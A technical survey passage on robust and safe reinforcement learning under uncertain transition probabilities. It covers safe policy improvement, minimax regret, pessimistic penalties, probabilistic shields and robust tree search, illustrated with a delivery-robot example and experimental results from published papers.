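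In one example, the old policy makes a poor choice in a state the planner understands well, then goes through a second state whose outcome is very uncertain. The best policy corrects the first choice but goes through the same uncertain state. It returns 11 if the outcome is good and −9 if it is bad, while the old policy returns 10 or −10. The usual check rejects the best policy because it compares that policy's worst return, −9, with the old policy's best return, 10. The joint comparison accepts it because it compares both policies under the same outcome, and the best policy is better by 1 in either case.

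However, solving the joint problem exactly is NP-hard, even for a rectangular set. The worst case is a single transition function that hurts the new policy while helping the old one. Because the two policies visit states at different rates, this function can't be found separately for each state-action pair. The best policy may also have to randomise. Suppose one action beats the old policy by 1 in the first of two candidate models and equals it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

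Petrik and his co-authors therefore simplify the problem by assuming that the transition probabilities of the old policy's actions have no error. The old policy's value is then the same in every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust one. They justify the assumption by arguing that the old policy usually generated the data, so its actions are the best known. Laroche and his co-authors object that if the old policy gives every action some probability in every state, the assumption rules out all errors and the method becomes nominal planning.

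Petrik and his co-authors tested the shortcut on a model of customers using a website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The battery problem had 1,000 state-action pairs, but only the probabilities of moving between ten price levels were uncertain. With few samples, the shortcut clearly beat the other methods on the website problem, where the nominal planner could do much worse than the old policy. On the battery problem, the shortcut did best in most cases. These results are averages over 40 runs for the website and five for the battery, which is too few to test safety. A method that made things worse in 5% of data sets would have a 13% chance of showing no failures in 40 runs and a 77% chance of showing none in five.

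### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping). The planner chooses a minimum number of trials. For any state-action pair with fewer trials, the new policy must take the action with the same probability as the old policy. The planner then gives the remaining probability in each state to the action that has the highest value under the nominal model among those that meet the minimum.

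Suppose the robot's old policy took the short route 4% of the time, which is roughly that route's share of the records. If an action needs at least 100 trials before the planner may change its probability, the short route must stay at 4% and the long route stays at 96%. With a minimum of 10, both routes qualify and the planner sends every delivery by the short one. The method is cautious only in limiting which actions the planner may change, and it never subtracts anything from a value estimate.

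If the minimum is $N_{\min}$ and no return can exceed $V_{\max}$ in absolute size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's true value is at most ζ below the old one's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\bigl(\text{estimated improvement}\bigr)$$

This bound is far too loose for realistic data. On the 25-square grid, with a minimum of 20 trials and 90% confidence, its first term is about 126, while the best policy is worth only 0.6. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat the minimum number of trials as a setting to tune.

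SPIBB nevertheless worked well in experiments. On the grid, another measure was a policy's average true value over the worst 1% of data sets. By this measure, the SPIBB policies beat the old policy, except that they fell slightly below it when the minimum count was low and only ten episodes were recorded. The nominal planner often did worse than the old policy, sometimes even with large data sets, because the old policy had tried some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two cases of them. A SPIBB variant that can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely tried action did better still in most tests, although it has no guarantee.

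This caution helps more when the old policy is good. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and varied the old policy from poor to nearly optimal. When it was poor, the nominal planner was among the best both on average and in the worst 1% of data sets, while SPIBB was too cautious with little data. Only the SPIBB methods remained safe when the old policy was very good. The researchers also trained neural networks on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions to steer a simulated helicopter, with 300 runs per setting. Standard deep reinforcement learning produced policies that were significantly worse on average than the old one. The SPIBB version improved average performance and, with a high enough minimum, performance in the worst tenth of runs.

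Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) later tightened the guarantee in *More for Less* by replacing each transition with a chain of two-way choices, in which the process either moves to the first successor or goes on to choose among the rest. They make this change only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same, but the term $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the formula. The required number of trials grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to the number itself. For 100 states, four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, γ = 0.95, 90% confidence and an allowed loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million trials of each action the planner may change, and the new one about 21 million. A second version, based on tighter bounds for two-way choices, still requires more than 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

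The improvement does help when planners tune the minimum. Wienhöft and colleagues started from a minimum that suited the original method, then used their formulas to calculate the smaller minimum allowed for the same ζ. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on three standard problems with 25 to 376 states. On the grid, the tightest version began to improve on the old policy with about half as much data as the original method needed.

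*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual restriction. This improved both average performance and safety in the main setting, but Wienhöft and colleagues note that its guarantee relies on an assumption that rarely holds. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) needs less data because it uses known links between transition probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also rules out actions that could be unsafe, which improves results, particularly with little data. Most of the guarantees cover only offline problems with a modest number of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends them to neural networks that learn while acting, by keeping each update close to the current policy.

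### Regret against the best policy

Operators without an old policy worth keeping can compare each candidate with the best policy for each model. The difference is the candidate's regret in that model, and a minimax-regret planner makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \Bigl[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{P}(s_0)-V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)\Bigr]$$

Rigter presents this as a way to find a single policy that is close to optimal in every candidate model. It addresses a shortcoming of the worst-case criterion, which may sacrifice return in the vast majority of cases to do better in one very unlikely case.

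For the robot, choosing the short route risks a regret of 3.70, which is the long route's best case of 9.10 minus the short route's worst case of 5.40. Choosing the long route risks a regret of 2.00, which is the short route's best case of 10 minus the long route's worst case of 8.00. With the present data, a planner who must pick one route takes the long one under either criterion. If the operators kept testing the short route and the frequencies stayed the same, the planner would switch to it after about 70 trials under minimax regret, but only after about 227 under the worst-case criterion. The switch comes sooner under minimax regret because regret also counts what the operators would miss if the short route turned out to be very good.

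That feature can be a drawback when no further trials are possible. Suppose the only alternative to the long route is an untried one, with a value anywhere from 0 to 10. A planner that minimises its largest regret would, if it may randomise, send 18% of deliveries along the untried route, and each of those could lose 9.10. The worst-case planner would send none. Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Rigter's method only approximates it, and he corrected an earlier claim that the method was exact under certain assumptions.

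### Worst-case backups as penalties

Much of offline reinforcement learning is cautious without using an explicit uncertainty set. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that value estimates for rarely tried actions can be badly wrong, and that Bellman backups then spread the errors to other states. The usual remedies are to keep the new policy close to the actions in the data or to lower the estimated value of unsupported actions.

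An interval backup lowers those values too. For intervals of equal half-width that nature can use in full, it subtracts the penalty derived earlier, which is proportional to the half-width. Since the half-width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, the robust planner is a nominal planner who subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions. An L1 ball of radius ε works in the same way. Nature moves ε/2 of the probability from the best successor to the worst, so if $x$ is again the total value of moving to a successor, the penalty is

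$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\bigl(\max x-\min x\bigr)$$

as long as the best successor has that much probability to give up. Otherwise the penalty is smaller.

Unlike a penalty based only on counts, the robust penalty depends on the values of the successors. A count-based planner who wants a guarantee has to assume the largest possible difference in value. Petrik and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for L1 sets. In the robot's repeated deliveries, with γ = 0.9, no total can exceed 100, so a count-based penalty for the long route would be 0.074 × 100, or 7.4 per delivery. The policy's lower bound would then be about 12, compared with 45.5 from the robust backup. Its nominal value is 80.2.

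Planners who use count-based penalties therefore usually tune the penalty's size instead, which makes the results very sensitive to the value chosen. Laroche and colleagues tested one such method in their grid experiment. With a penalty coefficient of 0.003, it was among the best methods on average, although it still produced some catastrophic policies from small data sets. At 0.002 or less it behaved like the nominal planner, and at 0.004 or more it ignored the goal, as the robust planner did. Laroche and colleagues found a coefficient that worked well by trying many and measuring the true results, which an operator with only a fixed data set cannot do.

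A penalty can also be smaller than the robust one, because it only has to cover errors that affect the return. For a single delivery, the planner can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to each route's average payoff. This requires two one-sided bounds instead of six intervals, and at the same 95% confidence level the penalties fall from 3.70 to 3.04 and from 0.74 to 0.61. This approach is harder to justify in longer problems, because the estimated future values come from the same data. Value-shaped sets achieve a similar gain by also ignoring errors that do not affect the return.

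Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, connect robustness and penalties for a different kind of set, which contains the probability distributions over models within a given radius of the observed distribution. They show that the robust value is at least the average value over the estimated models minus a constant times the radius. This lower bound takes little computation, but the constant they propose is the same for every policy, so subtracting the penalty does not change which policy looks best. The bound therefore provides a guarantee without making the choice of policy more cautious. To make the choice more cautious, the penalty has to differ between well-tried and rarely tried actions.

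Rigter's RAMBO algorithm also combines the two approaches in large problems. It treats offline learning as a robust decision process and trains a neural network to act as nature. The network learns to predict bad outcomes for actions that the data do not cover.

### How much data caution needs

The best theoretical argument for caution comes from problems with uneven data. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give an example with two options whose true average payoffs are 1 and 0. Each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the records contain only one trial of the worse option. That single observation exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, so a planner who picks the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 on average, no matter how many trials the better option has had. A planner who compares lower confidence bounds almost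 always picks the better option once that option has enough trials.

For $A$ options and $N$ trials in total, they show that the option with the best lower confidence bound falls short of the best option by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\ast\ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $N$ is large enough. $C^\ast$ is 1 divided by the best option's share of the data. In problems with many states, it is the largest ratio between how often the best policy uses a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. For the robot, $C^\ast$ is 1.04 if the long route is best and 26 if the short one is, so the same accuracy would take 25 times as many runs in the second case.

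Old policies tend to be reasonably good, so their records often cover good actions well, and caution then sacrifices little return. Its advantage over nominal planning shrinks when the data cover the actions evenly. In Laroche and colleagues' grid, the nominal planner became safe with 100 episodes collected by a random policy. Their robust planner still did very badly, which again suggests that its transition sets were too large.

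### When the radius does not shrink

These results concern estimation error, for which the uncertainty set should shrink as data accumulate. Planners also use robust methods when the agent will work in a different environment from the one that produced the data, such as a robot trained in a simulator. More simulated runs improve the estimate of the simulator but don't measure how far it differs from the real world, so the planner chooses a fixed radius for the set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues note that an uncertainty set need not represent ignorance that more data could reduce.

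A fixed radius can change the planner's choice. If the robot's operators let every probability vary by 0.1 on both routes, each route loses 1.00, leaving 8.10 for the short route and 7.74 for the long one. The planner takes the short route even though it has only 20 trials, because the radius no longer reflects how much data each route has.

Chen and colleagues compare how many samples a planner needs to find a policy within ε of the best robust value under two types of transition set, each with a fixed radius σ. They assume that every state-action pair is sampled equally often and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first type limits the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, and the second limits the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat P(s'))^2/\hat P(s')$. The table gives the total number of samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

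| Goal | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Best robust policy, total variation, σ from $1-\gamma$ up to nearly 1 | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Best robust policy, chi-squared, σ of 1 or more | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert\,\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |

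At γ = 0.99, a total-variation radius of 0.1 reduces the requirement by a factor of about ten, while a chi-squared radius of 1 increases it by a factor of about 100. With a total-variation radius of σ, nature can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability σ at every step. The robust values of any two states can then differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$, which is 9.2 here, compared with 100 for ordinary values, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. The shape of a chi-squared set depends strongly on those probabilities, and small errors in them can change the worst case greatly.

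The theorem concerns how close the planner gets to the best *robust* value. A large radius lowers that value and makes it reachable with fewer samples, so needing fewer samples does not mean a better return. The theorem does not cover the return the policy earns if the environment turns out not to have changed.

A planner may need to allow for both a changed environment and limited data. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) combines a total-variation set for the changed environment with extra pessimism where the offline data are thin. It covers large problems in which a limited number $d$ of known features determines the transition probabilities, and its method reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of at least about $d$ compared with earlier methods.

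### A test that could settle the dispute

The existing experiments favor safe policy improvement over plain worst-case planning when the operators already have a good policy. They don't show that worst-case planning with well-built intervals gives up too much return. Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with loose L1 sets, and they chose the competing methods' settings using those methods' true performance. They ran SPIBB with minimum sample counts far too low for its guarantee to be meaningful, so its good safety record is an empirical finding about those problems.

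A fair test would give every method the same data sets and confidence level, and fix all settings before anyone looked at the true environment. The interval planner would use Clopper–Pearson bounds and the known list of successors. Researchers would report the true return of each method's policies, on average and on the worst data sets, alongside the old policy's return. They would also count how often the true return fell below the guaranteed bound, or below the old policy's return when the method guaranteed an improvement.

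A test with 1,000 data sets for each sample size could measure a 5% failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the interval planner's bounds almost never failed and its policies earned clearly less than those of a method that failed no more than 5% of the time, the critics would be right that it gives up return for unnecessary protection. If the methods with higher returns failed much more than 5% of the time, the interval planner would be giving up return for a guarantee that the others do not deliver.

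## Does the guarantee hold when a learning agent acts?

An agent that learns while it acts influences which data it will have next, unlike an offline planner, which uses data that others recorded. It can also do damage while collecting those data. Interval sets can help the agent explore if it assumes the most favorable transition probabilities they allow, and can help it stay safe if it assumes the least favorable ones.

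### Optimism for exploring, pessimism for safety

A robust planner that always takes the long route collects no new data on the short route, so the short route's intervals never narrow. More generally, an agent that underrates an action may never try it again, and so may never correct the error. An optimistic planner, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in the same intervals, tries the short route. If that route is worse than assumed, the new runs lower its best-case value until the planner gives it up.

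Strehl and Littman built model-based interval estimation on this principle in the 2000s. UCRL2 also plans with the most favourable model in its confidence set, and replans whenever it has doubled the number of trials of some state-action pair. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, apply optimism to a harder problem, in which an adversary may change the losses of actions before each episode. Their confidence set gives each transition probability its own interval, and with probability at least $1-4\delta$ it contains the true transition function in every episode. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the agent's total extra loss relative to the best fixed policy is at most on the order of $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average extra loss per episode shrinks in proportion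 to $1/\sqrt T$.

Such a bound limits the total reward lost while learning but does not rule out serious harm. Suppose the short route's true probabilities of lateness and damage are both 0.1, which gives it a value of 8.6. If the observed frequencies settle at those probabilities, the optimistic planner will take the short route about 1,100 times before its best-case value falls below the long route's 9.10. About 110 of those runs would end in damage, compared with 11 if they had been on the long route.

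Safe exploration methods therefore often combine the two readings. They are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U} V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{P}(\text{violation})\le b$$

Suppose the operators set $b$, the highest acceptable probability of breaking a safety requirement, at 5% for damage per delivery. The Clopper–Pearson upper bounds on damage are 0.32 for the short route and 0.029 for the long one, so the agent may send about 7% of deliveries by the short route. After 200 runs of that route with the same outcome frequencies, its upper bound would be about 0.106 and the share could rise to just over a quarter. The agent learns slowly but stays within the limit. It can use the short route only because the long route's upper bound is below 0.05. If that bound were above 0.05, the agent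 could not act at all.

### Shields that keep a violation budget

A shield is a program that blocks actions that could break a safety requirement and leaves the agent free to learn among the rest. It matters most when the agent explores deliberately, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent takes a random action with a fixed probability at each training step. Most earlier shields required exact knowledge of the transition probabilities that affect safety.

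Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from Clopper–Pearson intervals instead. They first compute the lowest worst-case probability of a violation from each state:

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\beta(s')$$

with $\beta=1$ wherever a violation has occurred. This is the robust backup with the signs reversed, so the sorting procedure solves its inner problem. Requirements can also refer to the past, such as "after touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps". The state then includes a record of how far the agent is from a violation.

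The shield also keeps a violation budget, which starts at $b$ and is the probability of violation that the agent may still risk. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for every action and a new budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if each new budget is at least $\beta$ for that state and the worst-case average of the new budgets does not exceed the current budget.

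Suppose the robot has two deliveries to make and the operators accept a 10% chance of damage over both. If it takes the long route on the first delivery, the worst-case risk of damage is 0.029. A robot that arrives safely can then have a risk budget of 0.073 for the second delivery, because $0.029+0.971\times 0.073$ is 0.10. That budget lets it take the short route with a probability of about 15%. The robot could use the same allowance on the first delivery instead, but not on both. An earlier interval shield gives each state a list of permitted actions, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as safe but overly conservative.

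The shield is provably sound, which means that every policy it accepts meets the requirement under every transition function in the set. It also always leaves the agent at least one acceptable action. With exact values of β, the shield is provably optimal too, because for every policy that is safe throughout the set, it accepts one that earns as much. If the interval set has 95% confidence, the requirement holds in the true environment with at least that confidence, both during and after training.

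The bound on the return the agent loses through imperfect knowledge is much weaker. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so no return exceeds 100. Even if every model in the set were within a total variation distance of 0.00001 of the true probabilities, and some policy were safe by a margin of 0.05, the bound would still be about 18. It shows that the loss disappears with unlimited data, but it doesn't guarantee a small loss with a realistic amount.

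The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. For every state-action pair, the researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator and built intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They compared their shields with one that treated the observed frequencies as exact and one built from the true probabilities. The agents trained with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

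The point-estimate shield often failed to meet the requirement with small and moderate samples, although its agents earned high rewards. In Pacman, for example, the requirement is that the ghost catches the agent in at most 5% of runs. The interval shields met their requirements at every sample size for which the researchers could build one. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave intervals so wide that no policy could meet even a 50% limit in the worst case. With more data, rewards under the interval shields approached those under the shield with exact knowledge.

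The experiments are good evidence that ignoring estimation error makes shields unsafe. They are weaker evidence of the exact failure rate, because each evaluation used 15 episodes and the researchers averaged over three random seeds. A policy that violated its requirement in 10% of episodes would still show no violations in about 21% of 15-episode evaluations. The 95% confidence level therefore depends on the proof rather than on the experiments.

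The requirement also applies to each run, not to training as a whole. With a limit of 5%, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may cause 500 violations on average and still meet the requirement. In up to 5% of cases, the intervals don't contain the true transition probabilities. The violation rate then has no limit, and every copy of the agent that relies on the same shield has the same error.

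### Shields from recorded data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from the records of an old policy, without a simulator. The method is given the possible transitions, the unsafe states and the target states. It builds Hoeffding intervals from the transition counts and computes, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks an action if its worst-case probability of failure exceeds a threshold θ. If this would block every action in a state, the shield allows the safest action and any others within a small margin of it.

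The method then removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. Next, it applies SPIBB, which keeps the old policy's probabilities for rarely tried actions. Without the removal step, SPIBB would copy the old policy's unsafe actions wherever data are scarce.

The shield's guarantee does not limit an agent's total risk, because the shield ignores risk the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step it can choose a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.08. At θ = 0.1, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose only harmless actions afterward. An agent that always takes the risky action has an 81% chance of failing. The researchers chose to ignore past risk because doing so makes the shield easier to compute.

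The experiments covered four problems with 26 to about 118,000 states, and each was repeated 1,000 times. The shield improved average returns and the average of the worst 1% of runs, especially with small data sets. In the largest problem, another version of Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal when data sets were small. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

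The intervals may explain only part of the Pacman result. That model has about 470,000 state-action pairs, and the planner divides an error probability of 0.1 among all their transitions. By Hoeffding's formula, a pair then needs at least 32 trials before the half-width of its intervals falls to 0.5. With less data, the shield must rely mostly on its map of possible transitions and unsafe states, which ordinary SPIBB does not use. The prior in the estimates also weakens the stated confidence level.

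Unexpectedly, the fixed threshold also caused the old policy with its unsafe actions removed to do worse with more data in some problems. The extra data narrowed the intervals and lowered the worst-case failure probabilities, so the shield allowed more of the old policy's poor actions.

### Constraints enforced with a multiplier

Many methods for large problems put safety into the training objective instead of blocking actions. A robust constrained Markov decision process gives every step a cost as well as a reward, and asks for the best worst-case return among policies whose worst-case total cost is at most $B$. The usual way to train such a policy is to maximise

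$$V_{\text{reward}}-\nu\,(V_{\text{cost}}-B)$$

where both values are worst-case estimates. The program raises the multiplier ν when the estimated cost is above $B$ and lowers it when the cost is below.

The robot example shows why this does not guarantee that the agent meets the limit at every moment. Suppose the observed frequencies are exact, each damaged run has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.03 per delivery. The short route has an expected reward 0.36 higher than the long one and an expected cost 0.04 higher, so the agent prefers it as long as ν is below 9. It then damages itself in 5% of runs, which exceeds the limit. When ν rises above 9, the agent switches to the long route, the cost falls below the limit, and ν starts to fall again. The average over training may satisfy the limit even though half of the policies do not. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note more generally that such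 methods often work well in practice but provide no proof that the agent is safe at any given time.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, use a multiplier and a neural substitute for the uncertainty set. Their program adds random noise of several strengths to the next state, estimates the value of each disturbed state, and combines the estimates with weights from a neural network. They prove that such a calculation can match a robust constrained problem, but only if the weights allow for the worst transition probabilities in the set. Training fits the weights to observed returns without checking this condition.

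Wan and colleagues' formulas also appear to remove most of the intended caution. One equation is supposed to make combined disturbances count for more than their sum, but because the network's weights sum to 1, its only solution is zero interaction. Apart from a small numerical adjustment, the result is an ordinary weighted average over the noise levels. They report that adding the method to three existing algorithms improved safety and control in simulated tasks with carts, quadrotors and point robots. Those results show some protection against the kinds of noise tested, but they don't establish a worst-case guarantee.

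### Planning only from the current state

An agent in a large environment can also avoid solving the whole problem by building a tree of possible futures from its current state, picking an action, and planning again after the next move. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) adds the worst case to this search with an algorithm called Robust Sparse Sampling. For every action, the planner samples next states from the nominal model and estimates their values by searching deeper. It then assumes that a probability of up to ρ can shift from the best of these states to a failure state worth 0. With 50 samples and ρ = 0.2, the planner drops the ten best values, adds up the other 40 and divides by 50.

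The running time does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the search. The method's performance guarantee requires far more computation than is practical. With four actions, γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.2 and returns of at most 100, getting within 1 of the best robust value would take a depth of 110 and about 21 billion samples per action at every node. The experiments used a depth of 3 and 50 samples on one problem, and a depth of 5 and 10 samples on the other.

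On an 8×8 frozen lake, the researchers gave the planners a model that was too optimistic about the squares next to holes. Over 1,000 runs per setting, the average returns were as follows:

| Error in the model (ρ) | Robust search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

An ordinary search with the true model earned 0.249. The robust search was given the size of the error and the squares it affected, and used worst-case backups only there. An agent that had to estimate these from data would probably do worse. In the other test, balancing a pole on a cart, the ordinary search earned more when the unmodelled noise was low and the robust search earned more when it was high.

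*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) makes deeper searches practical. Its planner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the robust value of every action. For next states it has not sampled, it uses the lowest possible rewards in the lower bound and the highest possible rewards in the upper bound. It explores the action with the highest upper bound, discards any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, and stops when only one action can be best.

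On a 16×16 frozen lake with a true slip probability of 0.05, this planner kept nearly the maximum return at a depth of 11 even when its nominal model used 0.5. Ordinary tree search and an earlier robust method did much worse, and Robust Sparse Sampling took too long to run at that depth. When the assumed probability reached 0.6, the uncertainty set became so large that this planner was also too cautious. In a separate test, this planner took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision whether the environment had a hundred states or a million, while the earlier robust method took 11.6 seconds with a million.

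The optimistic and pessimistic bounds here account for unfinished computation, not missing data. They hold for the nominal model and radius given to the planner, so they can be used to prove that an action is best for that uncertainty set, but not that the set contains the true transition function.

### Assumptions the data cannot secure

A confidence level accounts only for the difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that more runs of the same kind may never test.

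The states must include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the short route damages the robot 2% of the time on dry floors and 30% of the time on wet ones, and the floor is wet on one day in ten. Over many days, the damage frequency will settle near 5% and the interval will shrink around it, although the risk on a wet day is six times as high. With only 20 recorded runs, all on dry days, there is a 67% chance that none ended in damage. If none did, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound would be 24%, which is still below the 30% risk on a wet day. Operators can solve the problem by splitting the data by weather, but only if they know that the weather matters.

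The operators must also have a complete list of possible transitions or know a minimum probability for every transition. The offline shield assumes a complete list. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test both options, and the minimum-probability version needs a certain number of samples from every state-action pair before it can produce a shield. An agent that keeps updating its intervals as it learns needs confidence sequences instead of ordinary confidence intervals.

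The guarantee requires the transition probabilities to stay within their intervals after deployment. In the shielding experiments, the agents acted in the same simulator that supplied the data, so the tests could not reveal a gap between simulation and reality. If engineers can bound that gap, they can add the bound to every interval as a fixed margin.

The reward and the safety requirement have to describe what the operators want, and the intervals don't account for errors in either. A shield against damage to the robot won't protect a pedestrian if no state records a collision with one. The probability threshold matters as much as the list of unsafe states. In one experiment, the requirement was to avoid bombs with a probability of at least 50%, so a policy that hit one in almost half of its runs would have counted as safe.

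Too few visits to a state-action pair can leave the agent with nothing useful to do, or with no policy that meets the requirement. The guarantee still holds, because an untried action gets intervals of [0, 1] and the shield will block it if it could lead to harm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling every pair in a simulator before training. For the bomb grid, which has 225 squares and five actions, taking 20,000 samples of each pair requires 22.5 million samples. An agent that had to collect those data in the real world would need a safe way to try actions before it had a shield.

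### Large and continuous state spaces

With continuous states, an agent almost never visits the same state twice. Every count is then 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals of [0, 1]. The planner can divide the space into cells, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A drone's position and velocity take six numbers, so dividing each into ten ranges would give a million cells. Trying one action 500 times in each cell would take 500 million trials. The intervals would also have to allow for differences between states in the same cell, which more data would not reduce.

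Reinforcement learning usually handles such problems by fitting a function, often a neural network, that estimates values for all states. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* why this can fail with worst-case backups. The robust backup reduces the largest error, while the fitting step minimises an average squared error. Alternating between them can make the errors grow without limit, even for simple linear functions. An earlier result rules this out if no model in the set makes any transition more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as the nominal model does. At γ = 0.99, this condition allows an increase of only about 1%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for damage on the short route allows a sixfold increase.

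Li and colleagues replace the intervals with mixtures of a few complete models. In an inventory problem, these models might describe low, normal and peak demand, and nature chooses the mixture separately in each state. Their method finds a nearly optimal robust policy, up to the error of the fitted function, and its memory use does not depend on the number of states. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which is about the slowest growth possible. But the set of mixtures has no confidence level, and the true model may lie outside it. For instance, if demand follows a Poisson distribution with a rate between two of the candidate rates, no mixture of the candidates matches it, because a mixture with the same average varies more.

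Shields can keep real confidence intervals in some very large problems because they only need to model what affects safety. In the Pacman game of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the coins can be in up to $2^{28}$ arrangements, about 268 million, for every combination of Pacman's and the ghost's positions and directions. The coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the shield leaves them out and needs only 4,624 states, while a neural network learns to collect coins in the full game. The guarantee still holds as long as all the game states that the shield treats as one have the same safety labels, available actions and probabilities of moving to each of the shield's states. Designers can check this from the rules of a game, but for a robot among people they would have to know in advance which features of the world can be left out.
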